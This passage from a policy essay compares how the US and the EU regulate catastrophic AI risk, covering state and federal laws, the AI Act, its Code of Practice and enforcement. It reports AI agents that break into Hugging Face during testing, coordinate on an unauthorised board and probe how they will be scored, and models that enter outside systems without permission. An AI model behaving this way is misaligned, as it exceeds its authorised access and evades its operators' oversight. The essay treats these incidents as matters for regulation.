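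In 2023, the Biden administration included the danger of a model escaping human control in its definition of a covered model, though nobody had seen this happen. Leonelli's account implies that American regulators would have set such a danger aside as theoretical. But a developer whose tests went badly could still release the model once it had filed the results. This requirement is closer to REACH, the EU's chemicals law, than to the EU's rules on GM crops.

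President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, ending the reporting duty after less than fifteen months. Three days later he told agencies to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. In February Vice President Vance told the Paris AI summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also said that when large companies ask for safety rules, governments should ask whether the public or the companies would benefit. Graff and colleagues raised the same suspicion about GM seed companies.

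The U.S. federal government's *Winning the Race* (2025), better known as the AI Action Plan, followed in July. Most of it concerned cutting rules, building data centres and selling American technology abroad. The law firm Skadden's summary, *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025), highlights export controls and security screening as defences against foreign adversaries. The plan also addressed catastrophic risk. It called for research on controlling AI systems, for government evaluation of frontier models' national security risks, and for federally funded laboratories to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers. None of these measures could delay a model's release, so they are the kind of precaution one would expect a government in a race with China to prefer.

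The administration and its allies also tried to override state AI laws. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing them as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it 99 to 1. That December Trump ordered the Commerce Department to list burdensome state laws and to consider withholding federal money from the states that had them. In March 2026 the White House published a four-page National Policy Framework and asked Congress to turn it into law (White House, 2026). According to Campus Technology's *White House Releases National Policy Framework for AI* (2026), the administration wanted the framework to supersede laws in states such as Colorado, California, Utah and Texas to "win the AI race".

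If the whole country shared a permissive tradition, there would have been little for Washington to override.

### California's veto and the laws that followed

In August 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers responsible for preventing catastrophes. Before training a model covered by the bill, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and a way to shut the model down completely. The developer could not have released the model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or enable "critical harm". Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year, and the attorney general could have sued for penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training.

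OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist. Many opponents objected that holding developers responsible for what other people did with their models would discourage companies from releasing models for anyone to download. Anthropic asked for changes, and after the legislature made some of them, it said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

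Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it selected models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them, so it might miss small, specialised models that were just as dangerous. But he agreed with the bill's sponsor that the state could not "wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before acting. He then asked Li and other experts for advice. Their June 2025 report recommended more transparency and a system for reporting incidents. In September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, which drew on that report.

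New York also ended up with a weaker law than the one its legislature first passed. The RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, about a week after Trump's order against state laws, but only after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban and made the text similar to California's.

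| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models that took over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train | Developers of models that took over 10²⁶ operations; the main duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Much the same as SB 53 |
| What counts as a catastrophe | Mass casualties from weapons; mass casualties or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks or autonomous crimes | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident | Much the same as SB 53 |
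| What developers must disclose | Safety protocol, audit reports, incidents within 72 hours | Safety framework, a report with each new model, incidents within 15 days | Safety framework, incidents within 72 hours |
| Can the law stop a release? | Yes, if the risk is unreasonable | No | No |

SB 53 covers only disasters in which a model gives expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. The threshold of 50 people is far below the mass death people usually mean by catastrophic AI risk, since a single airliner crash can kill several times as many. But legislators were plainly not thinking about ordinary accidents, because a crash caused by a faulty AI system would count only if it happened in one of these ways.

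SB 53 requires each large developer to publish a framework describing how it decides whether a model poses a catastrophic risk, what it does to reduce that risk, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. It must also tell the state about risks from models it uses only inside the company. The developer chooses the thresholds. One company could treat a 0.1% chance of catastrophe as unacceptable and another could accept 2%, and both would comply if they published and followed their frameworks. Californians can therefore learn about the companies' attitudes to risk, but the state doesn't impose its own. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

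Some of SB 1047's opponents supported SB 53. Meta called SB 53 a positive step. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had criticised SB 1047 and later helped to draft Trump's AI Action Plan, praised the restraint of SB 53's drafters. The differences between the bills explain this support better than any change in the opponents' attitude to catastrophe. SB 1047 could have stopped a developer from releasing a model, whereas SB 53 mostly requires documents that the large developers were already producing voluntarily.

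This is some of the best evidence for the commercial view. The same legislature worried about the same catastrophes in both years, but only the cheaper version became law. In both states the legislature had voted for a release ban, and the governor, who would have to answer for any loss of jobs and investment, got rid of it. But commercial interests explain why the rules were mild, not why the states wrote them. The selective view doesn't explain that either, since no AI accident in either state had frightened the public. Legislators acted on expert warnings about a harm that had never happened, which is close to a textbook case of precaution.

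### Voluntary tests and a compulsory shutdown

Federal policy tightened in 2026, as it became obvious how well the newest models could find and exploit software flaws. On 2 June Trump signed an order that asked developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. Participation was voluntary, and the order ruled out treating the arrangement as a licensing system. Officials would test models' hacking ability against a classified threshold to decide which ones the order covered.

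Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to selected customers and had just released Fable 5, a more limited version. It responded to the order by disabling both models for everyone. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the company understood that the government was worried about people getting around Fable 5's safeguards and using it to find software vulnerabilities. The law firm knew of no earlier use of export controls of this kind.

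Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It told the Associated Press that the letter had not specified the national security concerns (ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026). It also said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in a statute.

The department withdrew the order on 30 June. In a statement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick referred to a new evaluation of "diversion risks", meaning the risk that the models would reach the wrong users (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in return to search for security risks and deal with them, to tell the government about malicious use, and to help with standards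 for later models.

Wiener and Rogers judge precaution by how early and how strictly a government acts, and by that test this measure was very precautionary. Officials halted a popular product over a possible misuse and published no evidence that anyone had been harmed. They needed no new legislation because they applied an old power to a new hazard. The permissive tradition does not predict this, but rivalry between states does, since the order was aimed at foreign users and the stated concern was that a dangerous capability might leave American control.

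OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models in late June to a small group of partners at the government's request, and officials approved each partner individually, according to 高 (2026), *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said in the article that companies could not realistically refuse a nominally voluntary scheme once the White House decided that a model was a security risk. Five Democratic senators wrote to the White House to ask what standards it was using, and complained that its instructions kept changing.

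CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* described the voluntary framework, finalized in August, as a request that companies share previews of powerful models with the government. The White House had still not released the text on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, noted that the framework came weeks after AI agents had broken into companies' systems. Those break-ins cannot have been the reason for it, because Trump's order of 2 June had already set a 60-day deadline.

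Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* that the plan would exempt open models, whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) anyone can download. The exemption would be odd if the only aim were to prevent catastrophe, because a developer can withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers but cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. It makes more sense commercially, since Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia had argued against early restrictions on open models, and American officials did not want to leave that market to Chinese developers.

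### The Hugging Face break-in and California's lawsuit

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but about 1,200 exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and about 700 took part in the attack. METR thought most of them were trying to find out how OpenAI would score the evaluation. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot".

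The incident was a real case of AI systems acting against their operators' intentions on a large scale, which officials could previously have called hypothetical, though it was not a catastrophe and nobody was hurt. It was also not the only such case. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four cases that Anthropic disclosed of its models getting into other organisations' systems without permission, and an incident at Meta.

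California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). Thierer recommends this kind of after-the-fact regulation. Officials did not have to predict the break-in or write a rule against it, and the lawsuit could force OpenAI to produce internal records that no disclosure law would cover.

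Lawsuits are a suitable remedy for this incident because the damage was small relative to OpenAI's assets, which would not be true of a catastrophe. The suit could still matter for larger risks, because it depends on whether the harm was foreseeable. Before July, a developer could plausibly argue that nobody expected hundreds of agents to cooperate in an attack. That argument will be much harder to make after a similar incident in 2027, so even a remedy that comes after the harm can lead companies to take precautions.

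Thierer's best argument for letting technology develop freely is that engineers find faults by running it. The July incident partly supports this, since OpenAI discovered a serious fault through testing and the public learned about it within weeks. But the test itself damaged a company that had not agreed to take part.

### From "hoax" to guardrails

Trump's remarks about AI risk changed a good deal during the autumn. On 14 September he called the fear that AI could destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Two weeks later he had lunch with technology executives and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI also signed it. Trump now wanted federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence".

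Under the accord, developers of frontier models should monitor their models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, including whether they break into systems they are not supposed to enter. An internal team and then an outside auditor should check that the monitoring works, and both should report to an independent committee of the board, much as in the risk controls of large banks. Mascellino reports that the accord creates no regulatory requirements, though it leaves open making the measures law later. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) sums up the terms for the companies as "police yourselves". Mascellino also reports that Trump called the accord morally binding, and the Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) quotes him comparing it to a constitution.

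In October Trump announced a task force on the subject, the "Super Intelligence Force", under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

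These remarks make more sense if one separates beliefs about the danger, the weight given to safety, and the rules. Calling the danger a hoax is a claim that it is very unlikely, and by November Trump was talking as if it were real. The condition about China concerns how much safety is worth if a rival might get ahead. The rules barely changed. Trump was under more pressure in September than in June, as incidents were accumulating, polls showed that most Americans were worried, and an election was weeks away. He responded with an agreement that the companies were willing to sign.

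### Bills in Congress

The most detailed proposal in the House is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page draft that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June 2026. It follows SB 53 closely, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and uses much the same threshold for a catastrophe, which is more than 50 people killed or injured or more than $1 billion in property losses. Developers would publish frameworks covering risks that include a model used inside the company circumventing oversight. The penalties are much larger than California's, up to $1 million a day. A company that ignored the law for a year could owe $365 million, nearly three-quarters of the annual revenue of the smallest company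 covered.

The draft would also override state laws on the development of AI models for three years, including the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, although state attorneys general could enforce the federal version. Brad Carson, a former congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called this a "generational mistake". A separate bipartisan House bill, sponsored in July by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, would give the Department of Homeland Security emergency powers to order a company to shut down a model, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

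The Senate went further, at least in private. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar negotiated a bill in September that would let the government stop a release. They never published a text, but Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, learned the main terms from aides and a lobbyist:

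- Developers of the most capable models would have a "duty of care", which means they would have to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks.
- The commerce secretary could ask a developer to prove that it was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).
- The government could block the release of a model that it judged unsafe.
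- The developer could challenge that decision in federal court.
- States could no longer enforce their own laws on some of the same risks, such as the use of a model to design a biological or nuclear weapon.

Unlike the EU's system for GM crops, the Senate draft would let a company release its model unless officials stopped it, so the release would go ahead if officials were slow or short of staff. The draft does shift part of the burden of proof to developers, who would have to show on request that they had been careful.

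The court challenge might matter more than the power to block. If judges asked for the sort of proof they demanded for asbestos in 1991, the government would struggle to block a model over a danger that nobody had observed. If they deferred to officials, as the court that upheld limits on lead in petrol did in 1976, the government could act on a reasonable fear. Morag-Levine's account of American law predicts that judges would have the last word either way. But AI companies replace their models every few months, so a block that lasted through a year of litigation would be nearly as effective as a permanent one. It would therefore matter whether a company could sell its model during the case, and the negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have.

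They also disagreed about who should test the models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted scientists at the national laboratories to check whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological or nuclear weapons. Cruz spoke only of biological and nuclear threats. None of the three mentioned loss of control in the statements that Rozen quotes, although the Hugging Face break-in had happened only two months earlier. That fits the prediction that governments in a race prefer rules against misuse, because misuse is easier to test for and such rules are less likely to hold up their own developers.

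On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce the bill within days. Less than a week later, Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). But on 29 September, the day of the White House accord, Cruz and Klobuchar said their talks were at a standstill. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the weeks between the election and the new Congress, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

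The companies disagree too. According to 高, OpenAI wants a single federal standard in place of state laws, and its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, has suggested getting several large states to pass similar laws that Congress could then adopt. Anthropic supports compulsory testing and a government power to block dangerous models, and it opposes overriding state laws unless the federal law is as strong. Google prefers an industry-backed body, under federal supervision, that would verify voluntary audits. A simple version of the commercial view does not easily explain Anthropic's position, since a government block had cost the company more than two weeks of sales that summer. Anthropic may have concluded that a statute with published criteria would cost it less than another block imposed by letter.

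Outside groups pushed in the opposite direction from OpenAI. In a September letter to senators, published by ARI (2026), a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies asked for binding standards written by the government, mandatory independent audits, and a federal minimum that states could exceed. The coalition argued that the summer's incidents showed "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks", unusual language for consumer and family groups.

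### The election and the case for light-touch rules

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins on 3 November and will take control in January 2027. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, predicts that AI will top the new Congress's agenda. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), in the newsletter Transformer, concludes that AI decided few races outside some local contests, but that the industry's campaign groups did badly and groups favouring safety rules did well. Transformer now thinks strong AI legislation is much more likely. Trump could still veto such legislation, and Congress would need two-thirds of both houses, or 290 representatives and 67 senators, to override him.

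Vogel argues that American precaution declined when Republican leaders stopped supporting new protective laws and voters stopped demanding them. Voters now show some demand for laws on AI, and three Republicans, Hawley, Cruz and Obernolte, have worked on safety bills. A reversal may start this way, but similar talks in September produced nothing, and a bill most needs the support of another Republican, the president.

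Supporters of light-touch rules see the veto as an opportunity. Londono (2026) argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, that members of the new Congress want heavy-handed regulation, but that any bill must be acceptable to an administration that prefers a light touch. This could produce a law that addresses the main concerns without giving up innovation.

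Thierer was making a similar case before the incidents. In 2024 he proposed a "learning period" during which Congress would stop states from regulating AI, modeled on the 1998 moratorium on new internet taxes. He argues that dozens of conflicting state laws would burden small companies most, and that legislators should regulate harmful uses under existing law and leave the underlying models alone. He objects that laws like SB 1047 regulate a model for what it might be able to do, before anyone has misused it.

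That objection is reasonable for biased hiring software, where a court can compensate the victims and the company can fix the fault. It is weaker for the harms that SB 53 lists. A state cannot usefully wait for someone to make a biological weapon with a model and then prosecute, and it cannot withdraw a model whose weights are public. Thierer's exception for irreversible and catastrophic harms might cover such cases, but only if critics can show that the harms are highly probable. The July break-in has probably led many people to think AI agents are more likely to escape control, but it did not show that the consequences would be catastrophic.

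### How much of this fits a permissive tradition

By default, the federal government lets a company train and release any model unless officials intervene, and a permissive tradition explains this fairly well. The only regular testing before release requires the company's consent. The accord leaves companies to police themselves, and California sued only after the harm had occurred. Even the state laws let developers write their own standards.

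The American tradition of permissionless innovation, in which regulators wait for evidence of harm, does not explain why legislators in several states wrote statutes about deaths that have not happened, including deaths caused by a model evading its developer's control. It doesn't explain the shutdown of June 2026 either. Leonelli contrasts American demands for positive proof with European willingness to act on incomplete evidence. That contrast would suggest that American governments would wait for proof in both cases.

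The method of Hammitt and colleagues counts state laws as well as federal ones. By that measure, American precaution about catastrophic AI risk began in October 2023, lapsed in January 2025 and resumed with SB 53 that September. But the measure doesn't show how fragile this precaution is. A president ended the reporting rule by signing an order, the export order lasted eighteen days, and the House and Senate drafts would both suspend at least part of the remaining state laws.

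## What Europe has done about catastrophic AI risk

European rules on catastrophic AI risk came later than the first American ones and are much harder to remove. The EU's AI Act began to bind developers of the most capable models in August 2025, almost two years after President Biden introduced his reporting rule and seven months after President Trump revoked it. Changing the Act takes a proposal from the Commission and the agreement of both the European Parliament and the member governments, so no single official can cancel it. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to order a model off the market. However, the Commission's first draft of the Act had no rules for such models, which weakens the case that a cautious tradition explains the final rules.

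### A law about uses

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its rules were stricter for riskier systems, and a system's level of risk depended mainly on what it was for (Mahler 2022, *Between risk management and proportionality*). The Commission wanted to ban a few uses, such as social scoring, in which public authorities rate people by their behaviour. "High-risk" uses, such as sorting job applications or scoring loan applicants, would carry heavy duties. Chatbot providers would have to make sure users knew they were dealing with a machine, and nearly all other uses would face no new rules.

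The model for this was product safety law. A company selling a high-risk system would manage and document its risks, check the system against the legal requirements and attach the CE mark, which also appears on toys and lifts. In most cases the company would do the checking itself. Grozdanovski and De Cooman, in *Forget the Facts, Aim for the Rights*, contrast the proposal with the EU's environmental and health rules, which deal with physical dangers that scientists can measure. The AI proposal dealt mostly with violations of human rights, which are difficult to quantify. It therefore differed from the rules on GM crops and chemicals on which Europe's reputation for precaution rests.

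The proposal had no rules specific to general-purpose models. A developer whose model could write essays, fix software and explain chemistry would have had serious duties only if someone sold the model for one of the listed uses. The closest the proposal came to addressing large-scale physical harm was its requirements for AI that controls critical infrastructure, such as power and water supplies. General-purpose models were already known, since OpenAI had made GPT-3 available to customers ten months earlier, and some computer scientists had been warning about loss of control for years.

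In 2021 the European Commission drafted the first comprehensive AI law anywhere and left out catastrophic risk, the AI risk that best fits the precautionary principle because it is uncertain, severe and possibly irreversible. If a precautionary tradition decided European policy, the Commission should have covered it. The EU's treaty endorsed the principle, the Commission's own guidelines addressed credible minority opinions among scientists, and Europe had no AI giant to protect.

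### How catastrophe got into the Act

Parliament and the member governments added general-purpose models to the AI Act during the negotiations. Some governments had raised the subject by the end of 2021, but it became urgent after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Parliament voted in June for duties on foundation models. In September Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, quoted the extinction statement in her annual address to Parliament.

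That autumn the negotiators settled on two tiers, with light duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for the most capable. France, Germany and Italy opposed the heavier tier, but it remained in the deal reached in December.

This history fits the view that governments are cautious selectively, when a particular event alarms them. The event here was a popular product rather than an accident. Between 2021 and 2023, European officials came to think a disaster was more likely because people they regarded as experts told them it was. Europe's precautionary tradition may still have shaped their response. American officials who heard the same warnings in 2023 introduced a reporting rule by executive order, while European officials already had a pending bill that would impose duties before any harm occurred, and could add a chapter to it.

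### Which models count

The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models and that significantly affects the EU market because of their reach, or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The preamble's examples include help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, and problems controlling models that do not follow human intentions.

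Officials can't measure these things in advance, so the Act uses the amount of computing as a stand-in. It presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each sustaining 10¹⁵ operations a second, would reach that threshold in about twelve days. Reaching Biden's threshold of 10²⁶ would take the same cluster nearly four months. In 2023, outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the European threshold covered at least one model that was already on sale, while Biden's probably covered none.

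A developer has two weeks to notify the Commission after its model crosses the threshold, or after learning that it will. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, but it bears the burden of proof. That burden covers only whether the heavier duties apply. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as subject to those duties, and can move the threshold as technology changes.

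Martin Ebers, a law professor at the University of Tartu in Estonia, thinks the threshold is arbitrary. In *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he objects that a model's danger also depends on its design, the quality of its training and how people use it, and that some models below the threshold outperform larger ones. He adds that the threshold was set mainly for political reasons, because France and Germany lobbied to keep Mistral and Aleph Alpha beneath it. If so, the commercial view explains where the threshold was set, but not why there is one.

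### What developers have to do

The developer of a model with systemic risk must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce the systemic risks it finds. The developer must also protect the model against theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It does not need anyone's permission to release the model.

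The Act is vague about how to do any of this. The detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which thirteen independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. One of them was Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who is among the best-known people warning of AI catastrophe. The Code names four risks that every signatory with a systemic-risk model must assess:

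- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- help with cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people on a large scale

The Code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Its examples of possible causes include deception, self-replication and a model resisting changes to its goals. In July 2025 no developer had reported a serious case of this outside an experiment. Leonelli's account of European regulation predicts rather well that the Code would cover the risk anyway.

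A signatory writes a framework that defines levels of each risk and says which are unacceptable. It then tests each new model, reports to the AI Office, and does not go ahead if the risk is unacceptable by its own criteria. California's SB 53 similarly has each company publish and follow its own standards, but the Code also requires signatories to leave a safety margin for what they don't know. Suppose a company will accept a 1% chance of some disaster, and its best estimate for a new model is 0.5%, but the evidence is too thin to exclude 5%. Under More's proactionary principle, the uncertainty would favour release, since nobody could show that the risk was too high. A company that took the Code's margin seriously would hold the model back.

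A signatory must report an incident within two days if it seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, within five if it is a serious cybersecurity breach (including a model copying itself out of the company's control), and within ten if it causes a death.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but the duties behind it are mandatory. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with those duties.

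### What the Omnibus delayed

In November 2025, before most of the Act had taken effect, the Commission proposed to amend it. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules on high-risk uses were due to start.

| Rules | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Eight banned practices, such as social scoring | February 2025 | Unchanged |
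| Duties on general-purpose models, including systemic risk | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Same duties for models already on sale before August 2025 | August 2027 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring, credit and border control | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as surgical robots | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
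| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or of children | None | 2 December 2026 |

The official reason for the delay is that the technical standards were late. Without them, companies would not have known how to comply, and many national authorities were not ready either. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide on an independent website about the Act, concludes that the amendments rolled back nothing already in force, which is right except for one duty. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, and now they must support their staff in learning about it. The Omnibus also gave the AI Office a larger enforcement role, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) points out.

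The Act's priorities are therefore nearly the reverse of those in the 2021 proposal. The Commission can now fine a developer over loss of control, which the proposal did not address, but the rules on CV-sorting software, which were central to the proposal, will not apply until the end of 2027.

### Draghi's argument

Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and head of the European Central Bank, made much of the case for loosening the rules. In his September 2024 report for the Commission on European competitiveness, he argued that the EU had fallen behind the United States in productivity largely because it had missed the digital revolution. Only four of the world's top fifty technology companies were European. He partly blamed regulation, counting around 100 EU laws aimed at technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. He wrote that many of these laws were precautionary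 and dictated how companies should behave to prevent harms that might never occur. His example was the AI Act's extra duties on models above the computing threshold.

A year later Draghi asked the EU to pause the rules on high-risk uses until it better understood the drawbacks, and two months after that the Commission proposed delaying them. It did not propose changing the systemic-risk duties, which his report had cited as excessive.

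Commercial interests can explain why the Omnibus delayed the rules on high-risk uses but kept the systemic-risk duties. The high-risk rules would cost European banks, hospitals, employers and thousands of small software companies money, while the systemic-risk duties fall on a few developers, most of them American. This fits the commercial view's prediction that Europe would find it easier to be strict about products it mostly imports. Another explanation is that the Code was ready and the standards were not, so there was no technical reason to delay the duties on developers. Both explanations predict the same result, so the text of the Omnibus isn't enough to tell which is right. But the Trump administration had threatened tariffs over Europe's digital rules, so keeping the ones that weigh most on American companies carried a risk that a purely commercial calculation might have avoided.

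Some critics wanted the Omnibus to change much more. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, published on Verfassungsblog, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues that the Act requires too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus only gave Brussels more time to fix this.

### The liability law that the Commission withdrew

The EU has done less to provide remedies after harm occurs. In September 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help victims sue. They often can't show what went wrong inside an AI system, so the directive would have let courts order companies to hand over evidence about high-risk systems. If a company had broken its duties, courts could also have presumed that its fault caused the system's harmful output, unless the company proved otherwise. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect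 of agreement.

An updated Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, covers software, but only private individuals can claim under it. If one company's AI agents break into another company's systems, the second company has to rely on ordinary national law. In the podcast interview *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the AI Act, discusses the gaps this has left and the case for a new European approach.

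The EU's approach is roughly the opposite of the American one. California had no rule that would have stopped OpenAI's agents, but it could sue afterwards. The EU has rules that developers must follow before any harm occurs, but has given up, for now, on making it easier to sue afterwards.

### Questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and require a developer to reduce a risk. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is more. A company with sales of $40 billion could be fined up to $1.2 billion, while SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation. The Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model. American senators discussed giving their own government a similar power in September.

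The Commission's powers took effect weeks after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and Anthropic had disclosed that one of its models had got into three outside organisations. Within the month, the Commission used them to ask leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, would not tell Euractiv which companies it had asked.

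On 11 September, when a journalist asked about OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that it was time for the providers "to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had never before publicly raised a recall in connection with particular incidents.

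In October the AI Office sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after judging the documents they had handed over voluntarily insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews. Virkkunen said the first requests had gone to the providers of the most advanced models around the world, and covered security (including whether developers run models in environments the models can't break out of), outside evaluation, and monitoring of how people use the models. By November the Commission was asking how many incidents there had been, where in the EU they had caused harm, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

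The Commission could open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission said it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Its case may be difficult because the Act exempts research and testing before release, and both companies were testing when their models escaped. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) presents the cases as a test of whether the Act covers such escapes.

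The EU treated GM crops differently, approving none for more than five years although nobody had shown that any of them had harmed anyone. With AI, developers admitted that their systems had attacked other organisations, and four months later the Commission was reading their letters. The main difference is in what happens when officials do nothing, not in any loss of caution. A GM crop stays off the market until officials approve it, so a few reluctant governments were able to block all approvals. An AI model stays on the market until officials act against it, and to act they need evidence that would survive a challenge in court. The need for prior approval may explain much of what looked like a European attitude to risk in the GM dispute.

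The EU has stricter written rules, but the United States was quicker and harsher when it did act. In June the Commerce Department took two of Anthropic's models offline within days of Fable 5's release. The Commission could not have done so then because its powers had not yet taken effect, but it has not restricted any model since they did.

### Calls for fuller enforcement

Several groups think the Commission is too timid. In November three AI safety organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, wrote to the leaders of the member states, joined by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and two members of the European Parliament. According to Uuk's summary of the letter, they want the Commission to go beyond asking questions and use all its powers, including fines and removal from the market. They also object that the most demanding duties depend on what developers report about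 their own computing and test results, and they want the EU to be able to check both.

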